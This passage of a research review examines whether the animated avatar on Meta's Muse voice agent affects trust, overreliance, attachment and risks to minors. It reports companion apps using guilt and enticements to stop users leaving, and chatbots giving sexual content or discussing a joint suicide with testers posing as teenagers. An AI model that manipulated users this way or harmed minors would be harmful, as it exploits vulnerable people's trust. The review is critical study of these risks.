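The photograph's effect depended on what Cure said about itself. When the device described someone else's pain, students felt closer to it than when it kept to facts, but when it claimed the pain as its own, closeness fell again. With the photograph, however, ratings generally kept rising as Cure's disclosures deepened. Trust followed a similar pattern. If this carries over to Muse, a user who gives it a human face will be more receptive when it talks about its feelings, while a user who keeps the cartoon may find the same words off-putting.

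This finding may not carry over to voice avatars, because Cure's face was a still picture, its lines were fixed, and the students replied by pressing buttons. Jang and colleagues also removed 21 responses as suspicious because they had arrived in a burst and differed from the rest of the sample. All 21 came from the group in which the device passed on someone else's experience, and the dip afterwards depends on that group. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone designs a product around it.

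Meta's default figure, Jolly, is a fuzzy cartoon that nobody will mistake for a human. The evidence conflicts on whether people therefore credit it with less of a mind. In a 1990s experiment by Parise and colleagues, people played a game in which both sides gain by cooperating but each is tempted not to. They cooperated with an animated human face but not in the same way with animated dogs, which suggests that an animal figure weakens at least one social response. Wang's Euler, the dog in the green coat, might get less cooperation than a human avatar.

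Other research suggests the opposite. *Wait for It* (2026), a study of delays in virtual reality, cites research in which less human-like avatars gave people a stronger sense of being with someone. The usual explanation is that a realistic face raises expectations the software can't meet, while a cartoon can exceed people's low expectations. Krajcovic and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhu and Broadbent in which people rated 3D digital humans as less human-like than a plain chatbot.

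A cartoon probably makes people more comfortable without doing much to stop them anthropomorphising. Jolly is a cuddly creature that nods along, but it still has a face, a voice and good timing, which are the cues that matter in Epley's theory. Designers who want people to remember they are talking to a machine would have to go further. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of voices in medical self-diagnosis, describes a proposal to give medical AI openly non-human characteristics so that patients don't confuse it with a doctor.

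Users who replace Jolly with a person may be better off choosing someone they don't know. *I don't like my avatar* (2025) found that people judge familiar faces more strictly, and suggests that familiarity amplifies the uncanny feeling. The paper studied digital doubles of real people, not AI assistants.

### Telling secrets to a face

A face seems to encourage ordinary conversation but discourage embarrassing admissions. In Zhu and Broadbent's experiment, whose participants were mostly students, people talked more about themselves with human-like agents but were less willing to share sensitive health information. The survey by Krajcovic and colleagues loosely fits this pattern. The avatar group gave significantly longer answers on the personality questionnaire, but the increase was not statistically significant on the more sensitive questionnaire about mental slips.

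Other chatbot research has found similar effects. *From robots to chatbots* describes a counselling experiment in which people disclosed less when the chatbot had a visual cue, especially if it also had an introverted personality. *Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment* reports that in some earlier studies, people answered sensitive questions in ways that made them look better when the chatbot was more human-like. Sproull's participants had done the same 25 years earlier. A face may make people feel watched, so they behave as they would in company.

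These results are mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that Muse's avatar will lead users to reveal secrets. Someone might mention a rash or a gambling debt to a plain text box but not to a friendly cartoon. However, the experiments involved short conversations with an unfamiliar AI, and people usually tell a familiar listener more.

These studies also measured only what people said. Muse users probably disclose the most by granting permissions, since connecting an inbox shares years of correspondence in one tap and doesn't require them to say anything embarrassing. A face could make people confess less and still make them more willing to grant that access.

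### More trust than the agent deserves?

Trust in an agent is a problem only when it exceeds the agent's reliability. Checking every detail wastes a user's time if Muse gets 99 out of 100 bookings right, but if it gets only 80 right, a user who checks nothing will miss 20 mistakes. The worry is that a face raises trust without making the agent more reliable.

*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people miss risks in AI agents, gives three reasons why users scrutinise agents too little. Agents save effort, and people who are saving effort tend to check automated systems less than they should. Agents also sound fluent and confident, which makes them credible even when they are wrong. Finally, a conversational style triggers the social habits that Reeves and Nass described, which lowers the user's guard. This argument is about style, but a face would presumably add to the effect. *Mitigating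 Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) similarly warns that people tend to forgive human-like AI and may be less inclined to check its accuracy when the stakes are high. Jang and colleagues also cite evidence that people lose less trust in human-like agents after mistakes, which benefits the company that makes the agent but is bad for users if the agent keeps making mistakes.

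Direct evidence that faces raise trust is weaker than these arguments suggest. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review from September 2026, found that users generally trusted text assistants more than embodied or voice ones, particularly in healthcare. It also notes that both studies behind this finding came from overlapping authors at one institution, and that another study found more trust in a physical body in casual settings. A survey cited in *What's the Difference?* concluded that people often rate human-like voices as more trustworthy, but that evidence on whether these voices affect behaviour, such as by persuading people, is inconsistent.

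A face could also make people more careful. Donath points out that human faces show puzzlement as well as agreement, and that these signals help a conversation along. If Muse were about to email Dana the plumber instead of Dana the friend, a doubtful look might prompt the user to ask which Dana it meant, whereas the user would miss the mistake in a confident sentence. Mistakes may also be more jarring when people expect more from something that looks capable, which could make them more cautious.

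This would work only if the avatar's doubt reflected a real chance of error, which is unlikely if Muse's facial expression depends only on the voice. The studies also give this argument little direct support, and the nearest evidence concerns text. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), people watched videos of a medical avatar. The written answer at the bottom of the screen contributed most to their trust, and the avatar's hospital uniform contributed least. People can check a written answer, so trust based on it is better founded than trust based on a uniform.

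### From conversation to approval

Nearly all of this research measures how natural a conversation felt, how much people said, or how far they trusted an answer. Letting Muse send an email is a different kind of decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguishes delegating a whole task from taking advice, because a system given a whole task may also plan and carry out actions for the user.

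Research on delegation has mostly looked at plans, permissions and confirmation. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that students gave an agent wide freedom on advice and low-stakes work, but wanted to confirm any irreversible action that other people would see. They objected more to unauthorised action than to incorrect output. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes a study in which people gave an AI agent everyday jobs, such as booking flights, and could inspect its plan and step in. This worked when the plan was good and users stayed involved, but trust was fragile when a plan only looked plausible.

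These findings suggest that people want a veto over the actions that matter, which is also Meta's stated policy for Muse. But a veto protects people only if they examine what they are approving. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites research finding that explanations can make people rely on an AI more without making their decisions more accurate, whereas features that force them to stop and think reduce overreliance but are less convenient. ChatGPT adds such a pause by requiring users to approve actions on the screen, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for this. A smooth conversation with an attentive character tends to remove pauses, which would be a reason to worry about Muse Voice even if the face itself had no effect.

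An experiment with planted mistakes could show whether the face does harm. Suppose an agent drafts 100 emails and addresses ten of them to the wrong person. With the face off, users approve 85 of the 90 correct drafts and four of the ten misaddressed ones. If they approve 88 correct drafts and seven misaddressed ones with the face on, the face has made them more willing to approve any draft. If they approve 85 correct drafts and only one misaddressed one, perhaps because the avatar looked doubtful, the face has helped them notice errors. Users might well report greater trust in both cases, so a trust questionnaire wouldn't reveal the difference, but the number of misaddressed emails they approved would.

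## Do a voice and a face make people more attached?

The evidence on voice is decent, but there is very little on faces. In the main trial of voice, people who talked to ChatGPT for a month fared about the same as people who typed to it. Outcomes varied more with how long people chose to use it and how personal the conversations became. There still seems to be no comparable trial of a moving face, so any conclusion about Muse's avatar involves a fair amount of guesswork.

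### Attachment, dependence, loneliness and time

Suppose a retired widower calls Muse for 20 minutes every morning to sort out his bills and then talk about last night's baseball. Meta can measure exactly how long the calls last, but nobody could tell from their length how he feels about Muse, because a confusing insurance claim could also take 20 minutes.

Attachment, a bond with a particular AI, tends to show when something interrupts it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked people every week how sad they felt when their conversations with an AI ended. At the end of the study, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it.

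Emotional dependence, as measured by questionnaire, means relying on an AI for emotional support so heavily that it causes distress or displaces other relationships. Walter is attached to Muse if he would miss its voice, but he may be dependent if he has stopped phoning his daughter because Muse is easier to talk to.

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* defines loneliness as a gap between the social connection people want and what they feel they have. The widely used UCLA Loneliness Scale measures how often people feel things like "I am unhappy doing so many things alone". It has no questions about AI, so Walter could become more attached to Muse and less lonely at the same time. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for company were less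 lonely, but the more dependent users among them were lonelier. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they couldn't tell what caused what.

### A month of typing or talking to ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, published the main trial of voice in 2025. They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a version with a neutral voice, or talk to one with a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence, and problematic (compulsive or unhealthy) use.

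*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same trial, reports that only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the final analysis. The researchers excluded people who missed too many daily tasks or surveys, or who barely used the chatbot. The results therefore describe people willing to use a chatbot every day, and leave out anyone who found the voice unpleasant and gave up.

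Hamada and Gu note that the medium made no significant difference to loneliness or contact with real people. In their revised analysis, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect on dependence or problematic use either. With roughly 327 people using each medium, the trial would usually have detected a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation but could easily have missed a smaller one.

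*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly more positive account of the same trial, reporting that voice was associated with better emotional well-being when usage time was held constant. But holding it constant undoes some of the randomisation, because participants chose how long to continue beyond five minutes, and their assigned medium may have influenced that choice. The plain comparison between groups is safer, and it shows that neither medium was clearly better.

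Heavy use was a much better predictor. Whatever medium they had, people who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more dependent and in less contact with other people. But Fang and colleagues did not assign the extra time, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. Suppose a participant's relationship ends in the second week, and she starts talking to ChatGPT for half an hour every night. She might report more loneliness at the end of the month whether the conversations had made her lonelier, comforted her a little or had no effect. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day wouldn't help, because the break-up came later. A trial that capped half its participants at ten minutes a day would be far more informative.

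The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for a month is better or worse for people than not using it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a review, reports that participants who started with more trust in the chatbot and found it more socially attractive became more dependent.

### Why voice conversations contain more emotion

OpenAI's usage records appear to contradict the trial. Phang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024, looking for emotional cues such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. Most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones.

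However, these users chose for themselves whether to talk or type, and people may well choose voice to talk about a miserable day and text to fix a spreadsheet. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, OpenAI reported that messages from people who typed contained more emotional cues on average than messages from people who talked. So most of the gap in the records probably comes from what people use voice for. Oddly, people using ChatGPT's older, clumsier voice mode showed slightly more emotional cues than people using the newer, more lifelike one. Phang and colleagues suggest that people weren't yet used to the new mode.

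The study's main analysis covered more than three million conversations and compared a random sample of voice users with heavy users, defined as anyone who had ranked at least once among a day's top 1,000 by number of voice messages. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Among 4,076 survey respondents, heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to mind when its voice or personality changed, though only a minority of either group considered it a friend.

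The trial found no average effect, which is reassuring about the typical user but much less so about someone who calls for an hour every night.

### What GPT-Live's safety scores measure

Both studies tested voice models that OpenAI has since replaced with GPT-Live. GPT-Live converses much more smoothly, so people may become more attached to it than these studies suggest.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), its safety document for the launch, includes scores for emotional reliance. When OpenAI introduced this kind of test for its text models, it explained that another AI checks whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. A score of 1 would mean that no reply broke them.

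On prompts taken from real voice conversations, the main GPT-Live model scored 0.82 for emotional reliance, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor. This was the only one of six categories in which the new model did worse, although the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI built the test around cases the old model handled poorly, which should have favoured the new one, so even an unchanged score would have been a little disappointing. On artificial prompts, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI points out that real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and that failures in them can be subtler.

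Neither score measures how users feel. Someone could still start planning their evenings around a model that answers every message perfectly. At launch, OpenAI promised to monitor emotional reliance among real users, and said that more than 150 million people a week use voice or dictation in ChatGPT. Even a rough comparison of heavy users before and after the switch would be more useful than the test scores.

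### Warmth, memory and a look the user chose

Talking rather than typing makes little difference by itself, and the best-supported candidate for why people grow attached to AI is responsiveness, the sense that the AI understands and cares. Kirk and colleagues tested this directly by varying the AI's behavior with a steering vector, which adds an adjustable amount of a learned pattern to a model's internal numbers. At one extreme the AI joked, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

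People with the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and felt better understood, by 10 points. They also saw the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points, although most still leaned towards "tool". The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. After a month, they had no measurable effect on people's loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People also didn't find them more helpful, which matters for a product meant to get things done.

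Kirk and colleagues report that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern associated with dependence. Sorting people by whether two noisy ratings went up or down will put some of them in every category by chance, so comparing the warm and cold versions of the AI is more informative. About one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 among people who also had emotional conversations.

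The effect was strongest at moderate warmth, and very warm versions put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that a typical AI model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the peak. A company that tunes its assistant to make a good first impression could easily end up there without trying to make anyone dependent.

In the same trial, giving the AI access to previous chats mostly had no detectable effect. *RealCompanion* (2026) studied ten people's conversations with AI companions and found that only 3.4 per cent of their messages depended on anything they had said earlier. An agent's memory may instead keep people using it because it is useful. If Muse has stored Walter's insurance history, he has a good reason to stay with it even if he no longer enjoys talking to it.

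Constant availability is another suspected cause of attachment, and AI companions can also start conversations themselves. In *RealCompanion*, which covered ten people, the AI opened the exchange on 217 of 430 days of use. That sample is far too small to show how common this is, but Muse can also start conversations.

The user's own choices may strengthen the bond too. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), a companion-chatbot experiment, people who generated their chatbot's avatar reported more rapport with the chatbot than people given a ready-made avatar (3.96 against 3.53). People whose chatbot had no avatar scored in between and did not differ significantly from either group. That suggests a picture alone does little for rapport and that an unwanted one might even reduce it. Wang may likewise feel closer to Euler, the dog he chose, than other users do to the default Jolly.

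A face that appears to listen could plausibly make people feel more heard, since faces prompt some social responses, but this idea is mostly untested. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) comes close to testing it. The study randomly assigned people to one of four animated characters, a text chatbot or nothing, and followed up about two months later, but it measured attitudes to the environment rather than attachment. Researchers studying Muse could use the same design to measure attachment.

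### Companions that resist goodbyes

A company can also keep people talking without making them fonder of its product. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges, said goodbye, and recorded the reply.

The apps' replies to 1,200 goodbyes were manipulative 37 per cent of the time. Some used guilt, as in "You're leaving already?" Others tempted the user with a secret or a selfie, or described physically holding the user back. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes in its review that five of the six apps did this. The exception was Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a declared social purpose.

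In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies worked in the short run, producing up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as ordinary ones. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment did not explain it. The same replies made them feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app, so time spent is not a reliable measure of affection.

De Freitas and colleagues studied companion apps and deliberately left out general assistants, and there is no evidence that Muse behaves this way. A live avatar would give a less scrupulous company another way to keep users from leaving, since it could look sad when the user went to end the call. Users who have long conversations may be the most exposed. In the researchers' data from two chat services, people explicitly said goodbye in between 12 and 23 per cent of conversations, but in more than half of the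 longest ones. Testers could repeat the audit on Muse with fairly little effort by ending a few hundred calls with the avatar on and a few hundred with it off.

### Company, practice and easier access

AI companions do make some people feel better. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas also worked on, measured loneliness before and after single conversations and over a week of daily use, with a control group. Loneliness fell, and feeling heard seems to have been the main reason.

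Longer trials are less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to text with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, Replika made no overall difference to people's loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games proved more habit-forming than Replika.

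Within the Replika group, people who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more human. Those who saw it as more human reported that it had affected their relationships more. This is the strongest reason to suspect that a face could matter, because a face might make an AI seem more human. But Guingrich and Graziano did not change how human Replika seemed, so other differences between the people who saw it as more human and those who didn't might explain the link.

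The short-term and long-term results are compatible. A chat can lift someone's mood for an evening, which is worth something if they are having a bad one, without changing how lonely they are in general. Kirk and colleagues found much the same thing. Mood improved slightly after warm conversations, but the improvement faded over the weeks.

The value of talking to Muse depends on what the person would have done instead, as benmtappin argues about chatbots in general in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* Walter probably gains if he would otherwise have sat in silence, but probably loses if he would have called his daughter. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) fits the second case. It found that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The study followed people's own habits over time, so it can't fully separate the effect of the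 companion from whatever made them want one.

Practice is a separate benefit. In *VChatter* (2025), socially anxious people rehearsed difficult encounters with AI characters, and afterwards reported less anxiety and more willingness to socialise. Their average loneliness score fell from 48.1 to 45.8. These were before-and-after measurements, so some of the improvement may have come simply from taking part in a study. Still, the participants were using AI to prepare for conversations with people, not to replace them, and a nervous candidate who rehearses an interview with Muse is doing something similar.

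Voice also makes AI accessible to people who find typing hard because of arthritis, a tremor, dyslexia or poor sight. For them, a voice mode may be the only comfortable way to use an agent. The face adds little for these users, and a blind user can leave it off.

### Does running errands prevent attachment?

An agent that books flights might seem safer to talk to than a companion app, because most errands aren't intimate. Shi and colleagues' results from the ChatGPT trial are the best test of that idea. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human.

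| Assigned topic | Share of conversations about emotional support | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 43.1% | 31.6%, then 43.2% | 82.6%, then 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 9.6% | 24.9%, then 34.4% | 80.5%, then 75.1% |
| Non-personal | Negligible | 20.2%, then 19.0% | 83.1%, then 81.6% |

A month of impersonal conversation changed almost nothing, which is reassuring for people who use Muse only for tasks like comparing flights. But people who could talk about anything moved towards AI nearly as far as those with personal topics, even though fewer than one in ten of their conversations were about emotional support. Muse Voice also lets users talk about anything. Someone can ask for a restaurant and end up talking about an argument with their sister, and Wang asked his Muse for advice about his boss.

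The groups already differed before the month began, by more than random assignment would usually produce with around 300 people in each. Perhaps different sorts of people dropped out of each group, or participants already knew their topic when they first answered. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting answers and still found that topic mattered. But they only asked people what they would do, and didn't check whom those people turned to in a crisis.

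One conversation may shift people's preference between talking to an AI and talking to a human, at least briefly. In Shi and colleagues' separate experiments, people typed about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to the stranger. People who had originally asked for a human shifted too. Muse users could likewise discover that the agent is quite good at emotional support without having sought it.

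People might also interact with Muse more often than with a companion app, and repetition seems to matter. In Kirk and colleagues' study, a single session with a warm AI had no detectable effect a month later on people's wish for AI companionship, while daily sessions increased it. But those sessions were conversations of five minutes or more. A ten-second exchange about a parcel is quite different, and an efficient agent could leave people with less to say to it.

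Researchers will have to be careful about what they count as dependence. After a year, Muse might manage Walter's appointments, bills and insurance claim, and he would be upset to lose it for practical reasons, as he would be to lose his address book. Researchers using a questionnaire written for chatbots could mistake that for an emotional problem, so it would help to ask him what he would miss.

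Meta could settle much of this with a trial. It could randomly give new users text, voice alone or voice with the avatar, and follow them for six months. Detecting a difference as small as a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,600 people in each group, which is a small number for Meta. A fourth group, kept on a waiting list, would show how Muse itself affects loneliness. With users' consent, Meta could also count the calls that involve no task, then switch the avatar off for a week and record which users are bothered by its absence.

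The worry about attachment would be justified if people with the avatar began calling much more often without a task in mind and saw less of their friends, however highly they rated the avatar. But if their calls only got longer, and they saw their friends as often as before and didn't mind when the avatar was removed, the face would be harmless entertainment.

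## What are the risks when minors use an AI with a face?

Muse's minimum age was 18 at its American launch, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), and KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* gives the same limit for Britain. The risk to minors from Muse therefore depends first on whether the limit keeps them out, and it isn't clear how Meta enforces it. The evidence about what happens to young people who talk to an AI comes from other products, and most of it concerns AI without a moving face.

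### Could a child get into Muse?

Meta doesn't require new users of its social networks to show identification, and mostly looks for minors after they have joined. According to Norton's *Is Meta AI safe?*, Meta uses software to find accounts that seem to belong to teenagers and move them to stricter settings, and sometimes asks for an ID or a video selfie. In *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences*, Meta says AI models now help its staff review reports of underage accounts, and that this was faster and more accurate than human review alone in its own tests.

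A new account opened to try Muse contains hardly any of the clues to age, such as classmates' birthday messages, that a 15-year-old leaves over two years on Instagram. Meta could partly solve this by refusing anyone whose Instagram or Facebook account it already treats as a teenager's, and it would be surprising if it didn't. But it is unclear whether Muse uses those age estimates at all. Testers could find out in an afternoon by trying to sign up with teen accounts.

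Meta has a stricter age check for its Quest virtual-reality headsets. Its help page says that users aged 13 or older may have to confirm their age with an ID or a payment card. If they use a card, Meta charges it a dollar and refunds the dollar within a week. The same check would suit an agent that many people connect to a card anyway, though plenty of teenagers have debit cards.

Meta plans to bring Muse to its AI glasses, which require an account that people in most regions can open from the age of 13. They enter their own birthday when they sign up. Under Meta's device terms, its other products keep their own minimum ages, so a 14-year-old can be allowed to own the glasses but be four years too young for Muse. Blocking Muse by birthday would stop 14-year-olds who entered their real one, but not those who claimed to be adults.

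The Muse Charm went on sale three weeks before Christmas, and an adult might well give one to a ten-year-old as a present. The White Hatter's *Meta’s New AI “Muse Charm”* (2026), advice from a Canadian group that teaches online safety, told parents to consider emotional attachment and whether a child is developmentally ready for a companion they can carry everywhere. The advice is sensible, but it isn't a research finding, because nobody outside Meta had used the device when the group published it.

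The easiest way for a child to reach Muse is through a parent's unlocked phone, which requires no lie about age. A six-year-old who taps the phone icon in Muse and gets Jolly, the fuzzy cartoon, is talking to an agent that may have access to the parent's email, calendar and payment card. Something similar happened with a simpler product in 2017, when a six-year-old in Texas talked to her family's Amazon Echo about a dollhouse and cookies, and both arrived.

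Muse should ask before it buys anything, but a child holding the phone can tap "approve". KBY Technologies reports that the BBC's technology editor found Muse's constant requests for permission reassuring but annoying, and that a setting makes them less frequent. A parent who changes that setting for convenience also removes a check on what the child can do. Muse also remembers what it learns about its user, so even a harmless call with a child might lead it to recommend children's products to the parent.

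Muse can store information in its memory about children who never use it. Meta suggests that people in Britain use the agent to organise the school calendar, which contains a child's name, school and whereabouts at particular times.

### Meta's record with teenagers

An undisclosed age check is harder to trust from Meta than it might be from another company, because of what journalists found about Meta in 2025.

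In April of that year, The Wall Street Journal reported on months of test conversations with Meta's chatbots, some of them from accounts registered to minors. A bot using the wrestler John Cena's licensed voice engaged in a graphic sexual scenario with a tester who said she was a 14-year-old girl. Meta called the tests manufactured and estimated that sexual content made up 0.02 per cent of the replies its AI gave to under-18s in a month. It nevertheless stopped accounts registered to minors from using its main assistant for sexual role-play. Determined testers find behaviour that most users never see, but Meta's AI sends under-18s so many replies that 0.02 per cent is still a large number.

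On 14 August, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and one example approved telling a shirtless eight-year-old that every inch of him was a masterpiece. The rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. BrightCanary, which sells parental monitoring software, judged in its newsletter item *Meta’s Chatbot Has Inappropriate Conversations With Kids* that some of the permitted examples came very close to breaking this rule.

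This was worse for Meta than the test conversations, because the problem was the rule itself rather than a chatbot that might have broken a good rule by accident. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The document predates Muse by a year, and it set out what Meta would tolerate, so it doesn't show how often such conversations took place.

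Meta then tightened its rules in stages:

- In late August 2025 it said it was training its AI not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or to have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them.
- In October it previewed controls that would let parents switch off their teenager's private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see which topics came up.
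- In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters on all its apps until a new version with those controls was ready. The suspension covered people who had given a teenager's birthday and people whom Meta's software suspected of being teenagers.

Meta set no date for ending the suspension, and it left the general Meta AI assistant open to teenagers. A 15-year-old whom Meta considers too young for its characters and for Muse can still ask Meta AI for advice about a break-up. That may be a reasonable place to draw the line, because the assistant has no face or invented life story, but young people can confide in a plain assistant too.

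Meta has also had problems with age limits in virtual reality. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers told a Senate committee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children there. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The Tangible Harms of Virtual Reality* summarises the testimony under a heading that calls the platform "Full of Underage Children". The centre is a campaign group, and the witnesses were unhappy with Meta's research policy when they left. Meta dismissed the claims as nonsense based on selected documents. Virtual reality is still a useful precedent for Muse, because it is another Meta product in which people meet animated figures and the company has to work out who is using it.

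### What teenagers use AI for

The results of the two best-known American surveys seem to differ on how common AI companionship is among teenagers. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. That autumn, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 people of the same ages and found that 64 per cent used chatbots, but only 16 per cent had used one for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice.

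Most of the difference comes from the questions. Common Sense Media asked about "digital friends or characters", and many teenagers who said yes had used them out of curiosity or for entertainment. Pew asked about particular uses of chatbots in general, and the most common were looking things up (57 per cent) and schoolwork (54 per cent). Someone who chatted briefly with a Character.AI character once would count towards Common Sense Media's 72 per cent but perhaps not towards Pew's 12 per cent.

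Pew's figure of one in eight is the better guide to how many teenagers rely on AI emotionally, and that is still a large number of people. Common Sense Media's survey gives more detail about those who use companions. About a third of the teenagers it surveyed had used AI companions for social purposes such as friendship, romance or practising conversation. A third of users had chosen to discuss something serious with an AI instead of a person, and a similar share had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. But 80 per cent of users spent more time with real friends than with AI.

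Neither survey gives separate results for AI with a moving face. Pew found that 20 per cent of teenagers used Meta AI and 9 per cent used Character.AI, whose characters are mostly still pictures. Most of these teenagers have probably never talked to anything like Muse's avatar.

### When testers pose as teenagers

To see how an AI behaves with a vulnerable child, adults open accounts with a teenager's birthday and pose as teenagers. Surveys can't show this behavior, and researchers can't ethically expose a vulnerable child to a product they suspect is dangerous.

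Common Sense Media tested Meta AI in 2025 by posing as teenagers, with help from psychiatrists at Stanford. It concluded that the safety systems "regularly fail when teens need help most", because the AI took part in planning dangerous activities and dismissed genuine requests for support. In one test, the AI discussed a joint suicide with the supposed teenager and brought the plan up again in later conversations. Common Sense Media rated Meta's companion characters unsafe for anyone under 18. Meta replied that it prohibits content encouraging suicide or eating disorders and was fixing the problems.

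The later conversations are the most relevant to Muse. Memory is convenient in an agent, but here it turned one bad reply into several.

xAI's Grok did worse when Common Sense Media tested it with teen accounts from November 2025 to late January 2026. The tests covered text, voice, the animated companions and Kids Mode. The testers found no effective age check, and Grok produced sexual and violent material even with Kids Mode on. Ani, the anime companion, took part in erotic role-play. Rudi, the storytelling red panda, was harmless at first, but in longer conversations it began to use the adult companions' voices and produce explicit content.

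Rudi is the closest case in this evidence to a child talking to a cuddly animated character, and the problem was his dialogue. A parent glancing at the screen would have seen a panda in a hoodie, so a cute face could make problems like this harder for adults to notice, even if the face doesn't affect the child.

In September 2025 two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published the results of 50 hours of testing on Character.AI with accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes.

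Testers recorded 669 incidents in 50 hours of deliberate probing, which doesn't mean that an ordinary child meets one every few minutes. The tests are much better at showing that a safeguard can fail than at showing how often it does, and none of them compares the same AI with and without a face. The groups that ran them also have a stake in the results. ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative campaign for tougher rules, and Common Sense Media has backed restrictions on companions for minors while working in partnership with OpenAI, which competes with both Meta and xAI. None of this makes the transcripts false, and a company that promises a Kids Mode has a problem if an adult can get explicit content from it at all.

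### Do children think the character has feelings?

Adults are polite to computers they know are machines. Young children are less sure what they are interacting with, but they are harder to fool than people tend to assume.

In a 2025 study by Pilyoung Kim and colleagues, 23 children aged five and six made up stories with an AI chatbot, with a parent, and with both together. When asked afterwards what each could do, the children credited the parent with more human qualities than the chatbot, but they gave the chatbot fairly high ratings for perceiving and knowing things. So a child of that age may well understand that Jolly isn't a person and still believe that Jolly can see the drawing in front of them. The study was too small to show how common such beliefs are.

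Kim, Xie and Yang ran a larger experiment with 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15. Each person read two versions of a chatbot's reply to an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot spoke like a friend who would always be there, while in the other it gave similar help but made clear that it was an AI. The young people more often preferred the friendly version and found it more human-like, more trustworthy and emotionally closer, though they thought both were about equally helpful. Those who preferred the friendly version reported, on average, more stress and anxiety and worse relationships with family and friends.

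The last result is the most worrying in this research because it suggests that the warm style appeals most to the children with the fewest people to turn to. But the children only read transcripts, so the experiment shows what attracts them, not how a month of such conversations would affect them. As in the adult studies, a warm manner had an effect even without a face.

The closest evidence on whether children confide in characters comes from a 2022 Cambridge study in which a small humanoid robot called Nao asked 28 children aged eight to 13 about their well-being. Some told it things they hadn't disclosed in questionnaires. The researchers saw this as a possible way to spot children who need help, which is reasonable if a responsible adult finds out. A child who tells Jolly about being bullied might get kind words without any adult knowing. If the child had borrowed a parent's phone, the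 parent might later find the conversation in the app, and the child could feel relieved or betrayed, depending on the parent.

Talking characters can also benefit children. Ying Xu and colleagues found that young children learned more science from a cartoon when its heroine asked them questions and responded to their answers. The producers had written the lessons, the conversations were short, and the character was not designed to prolong them. An open-ended call with an agent built for adults has none of those limits.

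### How rivals treat young users

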